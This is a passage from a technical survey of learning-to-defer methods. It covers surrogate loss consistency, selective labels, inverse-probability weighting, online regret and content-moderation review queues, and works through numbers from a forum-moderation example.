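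In ordinary classification with cross-entropy, an H-consistency bound does imply realizable consistency. If a perfect classifier exists, scaling up its scores sends the loss to zero on every input, so the minimizability gap disappears. In deferral, the softmax loss can't fall below 1.39 on cases that the expert gets right, and the perfect system may not reach that minimum, so the gap can remain. Realizable consistency doesn't imply an H-consistency bound either. The gated loss of Madras and colleagues is realizable consistent but not Bayes consistent, so it has no such bound.

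The bound compares a model only with the best in its class, so it doesn't help if every model in the class is poor. Estimating the gap requires knowing the label probabilities, which the designer doesn't. The theorems also assume that the score of each action can take any value on any input, which a limit on the weights prevents. Mao (2025) proves similar bounds for regression, where the answer is a number instead of a label, in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*.

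The square-root bound is loose when the best action is clearly better than the others. In the running example, with the fee, choosing the second-best action adds 0.10 on A, 0.05 on B and 0.25 on C. If the square-root bound holds on each input, it implies a linear bound, because any wrong action adds at least 0.05. The excess deferral loss is then at most 2/0.05 = 40 times the excess surrogate loss. For an excess surrogate loss of 0.0001, the bound falls from 1.4 to 0.4 percentage points. Mao and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result that allows some close decisions, provided they are rare. It assumes that the class contains a system as good as the best possible rule.

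All these bounds concern expected losses over the whole population, but a designer sees only the losses on a finite training set, and the additional error from this can be large. For linear rules, Mozannar and colleagues bound the true error by the training error plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of training cases on which the expert was wrong. With 30 features, weights of at most 1, 95 per cent confidence and the expert of the running example, who is wrong on one case in six, the term is about 14 for 1,000 training cases. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 74 million cases.

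Their simulations were much less demanding. In a test with 1,000 training cases where no system could be perfect, the lowest possible error was 7.5 per cent. Exact minimisation had an error of 11.2 per cent, compared with 17.8 per cent for RealizableSurrogate and 21.4 per cent for the best earlier method.

### How deferral weakens the classifier's training

The loss determines where its minimum lies and also how much the classifier learns from each case during training. Deferral can reduce a label's effect on what the classifier learns, even when every training case has a label.

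The gated loss of Madras and colleagues shows this most directly. If r is the probability of deferral, the loss on a case is

(1 − r) · (model's loss) + r · (expert's loss).

The gradient is the slope that training follows. The gate multiplies the gradient for the classifier's scores by 1 − r, so at r = 0.9 each step moves the classifier a tenth as far as it would without the gate, and at r = 0.99 a hundredth as far.

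An untrained classifier with two labels has a cross-entropy of 0.69, while the expert's error in the running example is between 0.10 and 0.25. Training therefore lowers the loss by raising r everywhere, including on A, where the trained classifier would beat the expert. If the classifier then stalls at an accuracy of 0.70 on A, deferring to an expert with an accuracy of 0.90 is the right decision for that classifier. The system settles at an error of 0.10 on A, although it could have reached 0.05.

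The opposite can also happen. In Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 experiments, a system trained with a loss of this kind almost never deferred. In the 2023 experiments, a gated system reached 55.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an expert who was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. Such an expert is right 55 per cent of the time if the guesses are spread evenly over all ten classes, so the system probably deferred nearly everything.

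The softmax loss has no gate, but it lowers the classifier's target. When one expert is correct, the gradient for the correct label's score is 2s_y − 1, where s_y is that label's softmax share. Training therefore raises the share when it is below one half and lowers it when it is above. With ten experts who are all correct, the threshold falls to 1/11.

Suppose each of ten experts has an accuracy of 0.90 on A and charges no fee. Without experts, the target for the top label is its class probability, 0.95. With them, it is

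0.95 / (1 + 10 × 0.90) = 0.095,

and the target for each expert is 0.090. The top label still has the largest share, but training now has to get one small share to stay above ten others that are almost as large. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the system wrongly defers an A case 22 per cent of the time with one expert and about 65 per cent of the time with ten. Each mistake is cheap, because the expert is nearly as good as the model on A, but the model loses most of the cases it should keep.

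RealizableSurrogate weakens the signal in another way. Suppose deferral has a share of 0.90 on a case and the correct label has 0.05. The gradient for the correct label has a size of 1.9 if the expert is wrong, but only 0.0053, about 360 times smaller, if the expert is right. So on cases the system is inclined to defer, the classifier learns almost entirely from the expert's mistakes. This lets a limited model specialise, but it leaves many labels almost unused when data are scarce, and it can leave the classifier poor on cases that it may later have to take back from the expert.

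Mozannar and colleagues respond by mixing their loss, weighted by α, with ordinary cross-entropy over the labels alone, weighted by 1 − α, so that deferred cases continue to train the classifier. The mixture isn't realizable consistent, and they use validation data to choose both α and a threshold for deferring. With a small α, the system behaves like one that thresholds the classifier's confidence, and it adapts more to the expert as α rises.

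With the same shares, the linear loss has an even smaller gradient for the correct label when the expert is wrong. It is 0.0475, one-fortieth of RealizableSurrogate's. The label's own share multiplies the gradient, so an action that starts with a small share recovers slowly. The loss with the best guarantees may therefore be harder to train.

Researchers have also studied underfitting. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) credit Narasimhan and others (2022) with corrections that designers apply after training with losses that underfit, and cite Liu and others (2024) on the same problem. Another remedy is to train the classifier before the deferral rule.

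### What joint training achieves in experiments

The 2023 paper compares seven methods over five random splits of each dataset, with 20 per cent kept for testing. The table gives the whole system's accuracy, in per cent, for six of them. It leaves out the method of Okati and colleagues, which relies on estimates of the expert's probabilities, whereas these datasets hold only the expert's answers. "Mixed" is the mixture of RealizableSurrogate and cross-entropy. "Threshold" sets a cut-off on the classifier's confidence without modelling the expert.

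| Task | Mixed | Softmax | One-versus-all | Separate training | Threshold | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, perfect linear system exists | 97.9 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 88.2 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-10, simulated expert | 79.5 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 74.7 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10 images, human answers | 96.9 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| Hate speech | 92.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 90.7 |
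| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.6 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 89.4 |

Results on the simulated task agree with the theory. The two methods based on realizable-consistent losses score almost perfectly, and the others are wrong on at least 8 per cent of cases. The gated loss does best on this task but worst on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, so realizable consistency does not ensure good results with a neural network.

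Differences are much smaller on the tasks with human answers. The CIFAR-10 test set has about 2,000 images with human answers, so sampling error alone is about 0.4 percentage points on one split. The error is similar for the hate-speech test set, which has about 5,000 posts. The X-ray test sets have only about 800 images. On hate speech, the best method ignores the expert during training. On two further X-ray conditions, no system beat the human alone, and RealizableSurrogate handed every case to the human.

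The hate-speech and X-ray data also overstate the expert's accuracy. Each case has several annotators, and the benchmark uses their consensus as the correct label and one annotator picked at random as the expert, so the expert's own vote helps determine the correct label. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying separate training first, exact minimisation for small linear problems, and RealizableSurrogate more broadly when accuracy is the goal.

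In 2024, Mao, Mohri and Zhong tested their losses on three of the same datasets, with three runs each. The accuracy of all six methods was between 91.6 and 92.2 per cent on hate speech, 96.3 and 96.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 with human answers, and 66.0 and 66.8 per cent on COMPASS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Most of these differences are within one standard deviation. Coverage varied more. On CIFAR-10, models trained with two of the new losses classified about 77 per cent of images themselves, compared with 64 to 68 per cent for the four earlier losses, so methods with similar accuracy can require quite different amounts of human work.

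In 2025, Mao and colleagues compared the linear loss with two earlier losses on four image datasets, using two simulated experts, each reliable on a different 30 per cent of the classes. The linear loss scored 92.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 91.9 and 92.0 for the earlier losses, and 65.4 per cent on CIFAR-100, against 64.1 and 64.9. The researchers do not claim an advantage on tasks like these, where no perfect system exists. On a simulated task with a perfect linear system, only the new losses came close to 100 per cent.

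The linear loss also deferred far more. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the classifier kept 27 per cent of images, compared with 65 and 79 per cent under the earlier losses, with almost the same accuracy. Mao and colleagues attribute the higher deferral rate to the realizable form of the loss. The loss's weak signal for labels with small shares could also have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

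## Do the guarantees hold when only deferred cases get labels?

The consistency proofs assume that every training case comes with a correct label and an expert's answer. Systems already in use rarely record both for every case. Suppose the forum uses appeals and later events to find the correct label for each message it sends to a moderator, but never checks the messages the model handles itself. The log then contains the input, the correct label and the moderator's answer for deferred messages, but only the input and the model's answer for the rest.

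Selective labels are labels that exist only because of an earlier decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended on release. A model trained on the released defendants estimates the chance of reoffending among them, not among all defendants.

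### When every input has some chance of a label

Suppose a designer trains a new model once, on a fixed log. Write π(x) for the probability that a message with input x has a label in the log. Training on the labelled messages minimises, up to a constant factor,

average over x of π(x) · (expected surrogate loss on labelled messages with input x).

If selection depends only on the input, every message with input x has the same probability π(x) of getting a label, whatever the correct answer is and whatever the moderator would say. The expected loss for input x is then the same on labelled messages as on all messages, and selection only multiplies it by π(x) in the training objective. An unrestricted model chooses its scores separately for each input, and multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't move its minimum. Mozannar and Sontag's loss therefore still leads to the best rule, provided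 that π(x) is above zero everywhere.

But learning is slower. If the log holds labels for all C messages but only 2 per cent of A and B, 30,000 messages give 10,000 labels on C and 200 each on A and B. Estimating the moderator's accuracy on B to within 0.05 takes about 300 answers, so the forum would need about 45,000 messages.

### Weighting by the inverse selection probability

A restricted model has to trade some inputs off against others, and π(x) then affects the result. Suppose the deferral rule is too simple to separate B from C, so it must defer both or keep both. Deferring raises the loss by 0.05 on each B message and lowers it by 0.25 on each C message. B and C are equally common, so the rule should defer both, which gives an average loss of 0.183.

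Suppose an old policy sent moderators 60 per cent of B messages and 10 per cent of C messages. In the log, deferring both kinds adds 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.030 to the loss on B messages and saves only 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 on C messages. Training therefore defers neither kind, and the average loss is 0.25.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing the loss on each labelled message by its selection probability. Each B message then counts 1.67 times and each C message 10 times, which restores the original proportions. Montreuil and colleagues use this method for a system that buys advice on only some training cases. They prove that the weighted loss has the right average for any fixed model if the selection probability is known and positive and if selection, given the input and past records, does not depend on the current label or the outcome of the advice. Their consistency bound then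 also holds for the partial data.

The drawback is higher variance. Let Z be 1 when the model is wrong on a message and 0 when it is right, with average μ. If each of n messages has probability ρ of getting a label, the weighted estimate of μ has variance

[Var(Z)/ρ + (1/ρ − 1) · μ²] / n.

For the model's error on 1,000 C messages, with ρ = 0.10, this gives a standard error of 0.066, compared with 0.016 if every message had a label. The second term comes from chance variation in how many messages get labels. Dividing by the total weight instead of by n removes this term in large samples and lowers the standard error to 0.050, the same as 100 labels would give without weighting.

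### When a fixed threshold decides

Deferral rules usually apply a threshold, so the deferral probability π(x) is 1 for some inputs and 0 for others. Weighting cannot correct for a probability of zero. The training loss has no term for the inputs that the model kept, so it does not depend on how the model treats them.

If the old rule deferred only C, for example, the log has labels only for C. A new system that defers everything fits this log as well as the best rule does, but its average loss is 0.217 instead of 0.167. A system that kept A and B and got them all wrong would fit equally well, with an average loss of 0.733. The consistency guarantee still holds for the population the log represents, which is only C messages. In practice, a network extrapolates from C to the other kinds, and its answers there depend on its design and starting weights rather than on labeled examples.

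The log can still show whether past deferrals helped. A designer can run the model on each deferred message and compare its answer and the moderator's with the label. On C, the model is wrong 45 per cent of the time and the moderator 15 per cent, so deferral prevented 0.30 errors per message, or 0.25 after subtracting the fee. This comparison gives the effect of deferral only for the messages that the system deferred.

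Labels on deferred messages near the threshold support limited extrapolation. Suppose a system defers whenever its confidence is below 0.80, and on deferred messages with confidence between 0.78 and 0.80 the model is wrong 30 per cent of the time and the moderator 15 per cent. If error rates change smoothly with confidence, deferring messages just above 0.80 would probably reduce errors too, so the designer should raise the threshold slightly. The comparison does not show whether to defer messages with a confidence of 0.95.

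### When selection uses information that the model lacks

A person who chooses which cases to review may know things that the model's input omits. Suppose the correct label is "flag" for 55 per cent of C messages. Users report 80 per cent of the messages that should be flagged and 20 per cent of the others, and the forum sends moderators exactly the reported ones. The share of logged C messages whose correct label is "flag" is then

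(0.55 × 0.80) / (0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.20) = 0.83.

A model without access to the reports learns a class probability of 0.83 on C instead of 0.55. Its estimated error there is 0.17, below the 0.20 cost of deferral, so it keeps messages that it should defer. Inverse-probability weighting doesn't correct the estimate. Given the model's input, every C message has the same overall chance of selection, 0.53, so they all get the same weight and the estimate stays at 0.83.

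To correct the bias, the forum has to record whether users reported each message and send moderators some of the unreported ones. If it sends a random tenth of them and gives each a weight of 10, the weighted share of "flag" returns to 0.55. The forum could also give the reports to the model as an input.

A log produced by a model's own deferral rule doesn't have this bias if the new model sees every feature that the old rule used. But the rule is usually a fixed threshold, so some inputs never get labels. Human decisions can cause both problems, because people may use unrecorded information and may always decide some kinds of case the same way. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that New Hampshire may deny pre-trial release to people arrested for murder, so the data may contain no outcomes for them.

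### Using consistent human decisions as labels

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose to fill such gaps with the human decisions. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is known for every case. Where the predicted chance of a label is below 5 per cent, they add the case to the training data with the human's implied prediction as its label. They then weight the remaining cases by inverse selection probability. The method assumes that experts are right when they consistently make the same decision about a kind of case.

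They tested it on referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and only those referrals have a label, which is whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. On the real data, adding the human decisions made no difference to overall performance. Few referrals were of a kind that workers almost always declined to investigate, and the model trained on observed outcomes already gave those a fairly low risk.

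They also built a partly artificial version of the data, in which workers screened in only some of the referrals whose predicted chance of being screened in was above 90 per cent. All other referrals counted as correctly screened out. The model trained only on observed outcomes failed to give low risk to cases that workers had confidently and correctly screened out. Its ordinary test results did not show this failure, because the labelled test cases had been selected in the same way as the training cases. It appeared only when the test set included the screened-out cases. The artificial data favour the method, however, because workers were right by design about every referral they screened out.

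This method needs a human decision on each unlabeled case, but no such decision exists for cases the model kept. The closest substitute would be to treat the model's confident answers as correct. If the model were overconfident about C, however, its own answers on C messages would become training labels and reinforce the mistake.

### How a false belief becomes permanent

The problem is worse when the system keeps learning from its own deferrals. Suppose the model estimates that it is right on 90 per cent of C messages, when the true figure is 55 per cent, and its other estimates are correct. Its estimated error on C is 0.10, which is below the 0.20 loss for deferring, so it keeps every C message. It also correctly keeps all A and B messages. No message reaches a moderator, so retraining gets no new labels and the average loss stays at 0.25 instead of falling to 0.167.

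A few random deferrals are enough to correct the belief. Deferring 2 per cent of A and B messages at random adds

0.02 × (0.10 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.001

to the average loss. Deferring 2 per cent of C messages lowers it by 0.0017, because a moderator should have had them anyway. The trials therefore pay for themselves as long as the false belief lasts.

Keeping and deferring C have the same expected loss when the model's accuracy on C is 0.80. With about 16 labelled C messages, an accuracy estimate of 0.55 would normally be two standard errors below 0.80. Collecting those labels at a 2 per cent trial rate takes about 2,400 messages, assuming the system tracks its accuracy on C separately. If the overconfidence affected only a group that makes up 1 per cent of messages, collecting 16 labels from that group would take about 80,000 messages. Sequential algorithms adjust the trial rate as labels arrive,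 and some have a bound on the total loss.

Needless deferral corrects itself without any trials. Suppose the model's estimated accuracy on A messages is 60 per cent, when the true figure is 95 per cent. The model defers all of them, at an extra loss of 0.10 each, and gets a label for every one. The break-even accuracy on A is 0.85, so about 19 labels are enough to put the model's measured accuracy two standard errors above break-even. The needless deferrals add 1.9 to the loss in total, whereas the wrong estimate for C adds 0.25 on every C message for as long as the system runs.

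This asymmetry also makes early luck important. Suppose a system starts by deferring everything and judges each kind of case on its first five labels. The model has a 5 per cent chance of getting all five C messages right. If it does, the system starts to keep C, the labels stop, and the overestimate of the model's accuracy becomes permanent. An unlucky run on A only leads to more deferrals and more labels, so over time such a system tends to keep too many cases.

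The asymmetry reverses when the model gets feedback only on the cases it answers. For example, a plant-identification app might receive users' corrections to its own answers but never find out how botanists settled the cases it passed on. Overconfidence about C would then correct itself, because the corrections would reveal an error rate of 45 per cent. But if the model were underconfident about A, it would defer every A case and never learn that it could have answered them, which adds 0.033 to the average loss. The remedy is to answer a few deferred cases at random. Doing so for 2 per cent of C cases adds 0.0017 to the average loss.

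A system may also learn the outcome of every case, as a weather forecaster does. Montreuil and colleagues note that it then observes its own loss even on cases it gave to an expert. Only the expert's answers can be missing, so the error that can become permanent is underestimating the expert. If the system estimates that the moderator is right on only 55 per cent of C messages, it never defers them and never learns that the true figure is 85 per cent.

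### What past choices leave out

A log may record which cases the system deferred but no labels. Training a new rule to imitate those choices would only reproduce the old rule. Suppose two forums let the model decide every C message, and it was right on 90 per cent of them in one forum and 55 per cent in the other. Their logs would be identical, but only the second forum should start to defer.

The result of Charusaie and Samadi described earlier is stronger, because it applies even when the true labels are used to mark the cases where the model was wrong and the expert right. In both of their populations, the model is right on two thirds of cases. The expert is always right in the first population, but in the second is right only on the third that the model gets wrong. In both, one third of cases are marked, and the input contains no information about which ones.

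The best rule defers everything in the first population, for a loss of 0, and nothing in the second, for a loss of one third. Swapping the rules raises the losses to one third and two thirds. The paper gives two thirds for both, but the probabilities in its construction support this only for the second population. The result holds either way, because each rule still does worse than the other on the wrong population. The marks don't distinguish cases where both were right from cases where only the model was right, and that difference determines whether the expert is worth consulting. Mozannar and Sontag's loss function avoids the problem by using the correct label and the expert's correctness as separate terms.

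If the old system didn't record the selection probability π(x), we can estimate it from the system's past choices. Inverse-probability weighting with this estimate is valid only if selection depended on the recorded inputs alone.

### When only the expert's answers are missing

Sometimes every case has a label but few have an expert's answer. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, fill in the missing answers in three steps:

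- They train a network on all the labels to turn each image into a short list of features.
- They train a small model on those features to predict whether the expert is right, using the few real answers together with the images that have none.
- They give each remaining image an artificial expert answer, which is the correct label if the model predicts that the expert is right and a random wrong label otherwise.

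Hemmer and colleagues tested artificial expert answers on CIFAR-100. They grouped the images into 20 broad classes and simulated experts who were reliable on 60 or 90 of the 100 finer ones. With 120 real answers for 40,000 training images and artificial answers for the rest, Mozannar and Sontag's loss reached about 99 per cent of the accuracy it had with complete expert answers. On chest X-rays, 12 answers from one radiologist gave a similar result. The researchers found no evidence that artificial answers systematically increase bias, but differences in accuracy between age groups grew by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points under all three deferral methods they tried.

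Hemmer and colleagues chose at random which images had real answers, whereas a deferral log contains answers only on cases that an earlier rule sent to the expert. If the log covers only C, a predictor might estimate that the moderator is right on 85 per cent of B messages too. The estimated cost of deferring B would then be 0.20, below the model's error of 0.25, so the system would defer B, adding 0.05 to the true cost per message. Those deferrals would produce new moderator answers on B, which would show the true accuracy of 75 per cent. A predictor that underestimated the moderator on B would get no such correction, but this would do no harm because the model should keep B anyway.

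Another approach treats the missing answers as unknown quantities in a statistical model. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer* (2025), Nguyen and others do this with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing values and refitting the model.

A designer who can still collect answers may instead choose which ones to request. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of candidate deferral rules. For each labelled case, its algorithm picks one expert at random and requests that expert's answer with a probability equal to the largest difference between any two remaining rules' losses for choosing that expert. It weights each answer by the inverse of its overall selection probability and drops rules that perform clearly worse than the best. A zero probability doesn't bias the comparison, because it occurs only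 when all the remaining rules have the same loss for that expert. With a fixed deferral threshold, by contrast, the rules may disagree most about the cases that have no data.

DeSalvo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm never drops the best rule and that the excess surrogate loss of the rule it learns shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of cases. With two experts, 1,000 candidate rules and 95 per cent confidence, the bound on the excess is about 1.02 after 10,000 cases, which is above the loss's maximum of 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 takes about 1.3 million cases. In experiments, the algorithm matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40 per cent of the expert queries. The theoretical limit on the number of queries assumes that at least one expert, counting the model itself, is right on every case. The running example doesn't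 meet this assumption, because both are wrong on 4.5 per cent of cases.

Data that exist for every case can reduce the variance that weighting adds. Montreuil and colleagues simulated the method described earlier, in which a reference expert's answers exist for every case, and obtained each paid answer with probability one quarter. The method reduced the variance of the estimated error by 47.5 per cent compared with averaging only the paid answers, but a control with an uninformative reference showed no comparable gain. A forum with complete labels could use the model's own errors as the reference for the moderator's errors. In the running example, this would help little, because the model and the moderator err independently within each kind of message.

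## Can a system learn the right deferral rule from its own deferrals?

A deployed system has to act on each case before it sees the next, and what it learns from a case can depend on how it acted. Consistency describes the rule that training would reach with unlimited data, but not the losses along the way. Regret, which includes those losses, is the system's accumulated loss minus the loss of the best fixed rule in some class, chosen in hindsight.

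In the running example, the best rule loses 0.167 per case. A system that wrongly keeps every C case loses 0.25, so its regret grows by 0.083 per case and reaches about 830 after 10,000 cases. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of cases, T, so its average regret per case shrinks towards zero. That average falls to 0.01 after a million cases if regret is T^(2/3), but after only 10,000 if it is √T.

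The square root in the regret comes from close decisions. Suppose the expected losses of two actions differ by Δ. Telling them apart takes roughly 1/Δ² trials, and each trial of the worse action adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/Δ. The total also can't exceed ΔT, the regret from taking the worse action in all T rounds. These two limits are equal when Δ = 1/√T, and both are then √T. If Δ stays the same as T grows, regret can grow as slowly as log T.

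### What the system sees after each case

The achievable rate depends on the feedback. On the forum, there are four possibilities:

| What the system sees | Forum example | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The correct label, always | Later events settle every message | The answers of moderators it didn't ask |
| The correct label, only after deferring | The forum checks only the messages it sends to moderators | Whether the model was right on messages it kept |
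| The correct label, only after answering | Users correct the model's visible mistakes | Whether the model would have been right on messages it passed on |
| Only whether the chosen action was right | Users mark each decision as right or wrong | How every other action would have done |

The last row is called bandit feedback, after a gambler who learns only about the slot machine he plays. With two labels, learning that a prediction was wrong identifies the correct label, but with ten labels it rules out only one.

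### How abstaining hides losses

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, place *Online Learning with Abstention* (Cortes, DeSalvo and others, 2018) in a line of work on learning from a panel of prediction rules. In the 2018 paper, the rules can abstain. Suppose the system follows one rule on each case and sees the label only if that rule answers. With the label, the system can compute the loss of every rule on the panel. If the chosen rule abstains, the system knows the loss only of the rules that also abstained, which is the fixed cost c.

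This can bias a comparison between rules. In the running example with c = 0.2, suppose the system chooses between answering everything, which loses 0.25 per case, and Chow's rule, which answers only A and loses 0.15. While the system follows Chow's rule, it gets labels only on A, where answering everything loses 0.05. The average observed loss of answering everything therefore falls, and once it is below 0.15 the system switches to that rule. It then gets labels on all three kinds, the average rises above 0.15, and the system switches back.

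This cycle never ends. The average stays near 0.15 only if half the observations come from each phase, and the phase that answers everything yields three times as many labels per case as the other. The system therefore spends about a quarter of its time answering everything, which is the worse rule, and loses an extra 0.025 per case on average. Keeping a separate average for each kind of case removes the bias, but the system still has to answer some B and C cases.

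If the system sees every label, abstaining can speed up learning. Lykouris and Weng cite several studies in which even a limited amount of abstention gives a better regret bound. Suppose two rules disagree on a case and each is right half the time. Following either one loses 0.5 on average, while abstaining might lose only 0.4. The system then gains 0.1 on each such case relative to the best rule that always answers. These gains offset the regret from close decisions between rules, which cause the √T term. The system has no such advantage over a benchmark that can also abstain.

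### Learning only whether the action was right

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies bandit feedback with several labels and several experts, whose availability can change from case to case. The system learns whether its own answer was right when it answers, and whether the expert was right and what the consultation cost when it defers.

Their algorithm scores each action and usually takes the highest-scoring one. On a share γ of cases it picks any available action at random, which keeps every action's probability above zero. It then updates the scores with a surrogate loss that has one term for the correct label and one for each expert. The system can calculate the label term only when it answers correctly and an expert's term only when it asks that expert. Dividing each term it can calculate by the probability of the action taken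 makes the loss estimate correct on average, as inverse-probability weighting does for logged data.

On case number t, γ is t^(−1/3), capped at one half. Exploring less often would reduce the loss from exploration but make the weights larger and the updates noisier. On the millionth case, γ is 0.01, so with two labels and one expert, a rarely chosen action gets a weight of 300 when the system picks it.

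Over the first million cases, the system makes about 15,000 random choices. In the running example, a random choice between the two labels and the expert loses about 0.24 more than the best action, which adds 3,600 to the total loss, or 0.004 per case. The average is small, but a third of the random choices are labels that the system rates as less likely. On a medical task, this would mean deliberately giving some patients the less likely diagnosis. Restricting the random choices to deferrals would be safer, but weighting can't make up for labels that the system never tries.

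To get from surrogate regret to deferral regret, Dang and colleagues prove an online version of an H-consistency bound. For the hinge-type surrogate that they use, it reduces to

deferral regret ≤ surrogate regret + surrogate gap + sum of the exploration rates,

where the gap is the minimizability gap, added up over all cases. The sum of the exploration rates is about 1.5 · T^(2/3). Dang and colleagues show that the surrogate regret is at most of order B · N^(3/2) · ρ · T^(2/3). N is the number of labels plus experts, B limits the size of the weights and ρ limits the size of the inputs. Expected deferral regret therefore grows no faster than T^(2/3), under these assumptions:

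- Scores are linear functions of the input.
- On each input, the scores available to the model are flexible enough for an excess surrogate loss to limit the excess deferral loss one for one.
- The surrogate gap is zero, so a single linear rule does as well as a rule chosen separately for each case.
- The chance of each label given the input never changes. Inputs, costs and the availability of experts can vary in any way, even the worst possible, but the whole sequence is fixed before the system makes its random choices, so it can't react to the system's deferrals.

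The third assumption is demanding, because a gap like the softmax loss's 0.17 in the four-group example would stay in the bound however long the system runs. The constants are also large. With two labels, one expert, B = 5 and ρ = 1.4, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 only after about 50 million cases, even if the constant hidden in the rate is 1.

Dang and colleagues also prove a √T rate when one action clearly dominates on every case. They define a label's value as the probability that it is right, and an expert's value as 1 minus the expert's expected cost. The top action's share of the total value must be at least 1 − 1/√T, where T is the number of cases and must be at least 16, so the share can't be below 0.75. The label probabilities add up to 1 and an expert's value is at most 1, so an expert's share never exceeds one half. The top action must therefore be a label on every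 case, which means the faster rate covers only streams where the system should never defer. With 10,000 cases, the experts' values can't add up to more than about 0.01, so every expert's expected cost must be close to 1. Dang and colleagues call the condition a theoretical low-noise regime and don't claim that their experiments meet it.

No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T in general, because the problem includes ordinary bandit problems as special cases. Dang and colleagues note that an older algorithm, EXP4, reaches √T for a finite list of rules, but it takes a lot of computation when the list is long.

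They tested their method on 100,000 news articles in four categories, with three simulated experts who each knew two categories and guessed on the others. The experts' knowledge and availability both drifted. The experts the system consulted were usually right about the articles they received, and overall accuracy rose during the drift. These runs used a different update rule and an exploration rate of 10/√t, so the theorems don't cover them.

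### When only deferral brings a label

Saketos and colleagues cite two studies, by Gangrade and others (2021) and by Baharav and others (2026), in which the system sees a label only when it abstains. This line of work is called online selective classification, and its guarantees concern the tradeoff between prediction errors and the number of labels acquired.

Abstaining at random more often reduces undetected errors but increases needless abstentions. Suppose the system abstains at random on a share ε of the cases it would otherwise answer, and changes its rule after discovering a single error. Each time the model would be wrong, the system has a chance ε of abstaining and finding out. It therefore makes about 1/ε errors before it discovers one. Over T cases, it also abstains needlessly about εT times. With 10,000 cases and ε = 0.01, that means about 100 undetected errors and 100 needless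 abstentions. With ε = 0.001, there are only 10 needless abstentions but up to 1,000 undetected errors.

### Queues that the system itself creates

Abstaining has a bigger downside when labels come from people with limited time. In Lykouris and Weng's model of content moderation, a platform decides whether to keep or remove each new post, whether to send it to review, and which waiting post the reviewers take next. The platform sees only the type of post. Reviewers always discover the truth and correct a wrong decision, but only once they reach the post. Each deferral therefore delays the review and labeling of the posts behind it.

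Let r be the expected loss per hour from the platform's better guess about a post, and let ℓ be the post's lifetime in hours. Without review, the expected total loss is rℓ. Review after d hours reduces this to rd if d < ℓ.

Suppose that one post arrives every hour, a reviewer needs two hours per post on average, r is 1 and ℓ is 400. The reviewer can check at most half the posts, so the average loss per post is 200 even with instant reviews, and 400 with no reviews. If the platform sends every post to review, the queue grows by one post every two hours, and after about 400 hours a new post waits longer than its lifetime. Reviews then come too late to help, and the average loss is again 400.

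A fixed threshold on the model's uncertainty doesn't solve this. It treats all posts of one type alike, so in the worst case it sends every post or none. Lykouris and Weng's policy, BACID, instead sends a post to review when

β · r · ℓ ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting.

The rule uses the queue length as the value of a review slot, so a slot counts for more when more posts are waiting. The constant β is 1/√(K · ℓ), where K is the number of types and ℓ is the longest lifetime. In the example, β is 1/20, so the platform admits posts while at most 20 are waiting. An admitted post then waits about 40 hours. Since half the posts are admitted, the delay adds an average of about 20 per post, compared with the extra 200 under either extreme policy.

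In general, BACID's average regret is at most of order √(Kℓ) when the platform knows the distribution of harm for each type. Policies that review nothing or everything can have an average regret proportional to ℓ. Lykouris and Weng prove that, in the worst case, no deterministic stationary policy has an average regret below √ℓ/6. This regret doesn't shrink with time because the benchmark is an idealised platform whose reviews cause no delay. The benchmark can also shift reviewers' time within a window of w hours, and BACID's bound grows in proportion to w.

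### Why optimism collects too few labels

A real platform has to learn how harmful each type is. Many bandit algorithms are optimistic, meaning they give an uncertain action the most favourable value the data still allow. Here, the platform would take the highest plausible loss from leaving a post unreviewed, send the post to review if that loss is high enough, and narrow its estimate with each label.

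Lykouris and Weng show that a system can fail to learn from its own deferrals. In their example, text posts are harmful half the time, while videos are harmful 95 per cent of the time and have 1/96 of the lifetime. Suppose that text posts last 9,600 hours, videos last 100, and a wrong decision loses 1 per hour. Reviewing a text post then saves 4,800 on average, while reviewing a video saves at most 100, even on the most optimistic estimate. The queue for text posts is always longer, so reviewers always take a text post. With probability at least 1 − 2/T, they never review a video in T periods. Without any labels for videos, the platform keeps them all by default and loses 95 per video on average, instead of the 5 it would lose by removing them all.

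The optimistic rule counts a review's value only for the post under review. One video review would displace a text review worth 4,800, but it would very probably show that the video was harmful. If the platform then removed later videos, it would save 90 on each and make up the 4,800 after about 53 of them. The lock-in described earlier can therefore persist under an optimistic rule when uncertain cases compete for reviewers with cases that look more valuable.

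The fix is to add a second queue for posts that the platform wants labelled. A post joins it when the confidence interval for the average harm of its type extends far enough on both sides of zero that the platform can't tell whether to keep or remove such posts. Reviewers always take posts from this queue first, but it holds only one post at a time, which limits the delay that exploration can cause.

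With this queue, average regret is at most of order

w√(Kℓ) + Kℓ/√T

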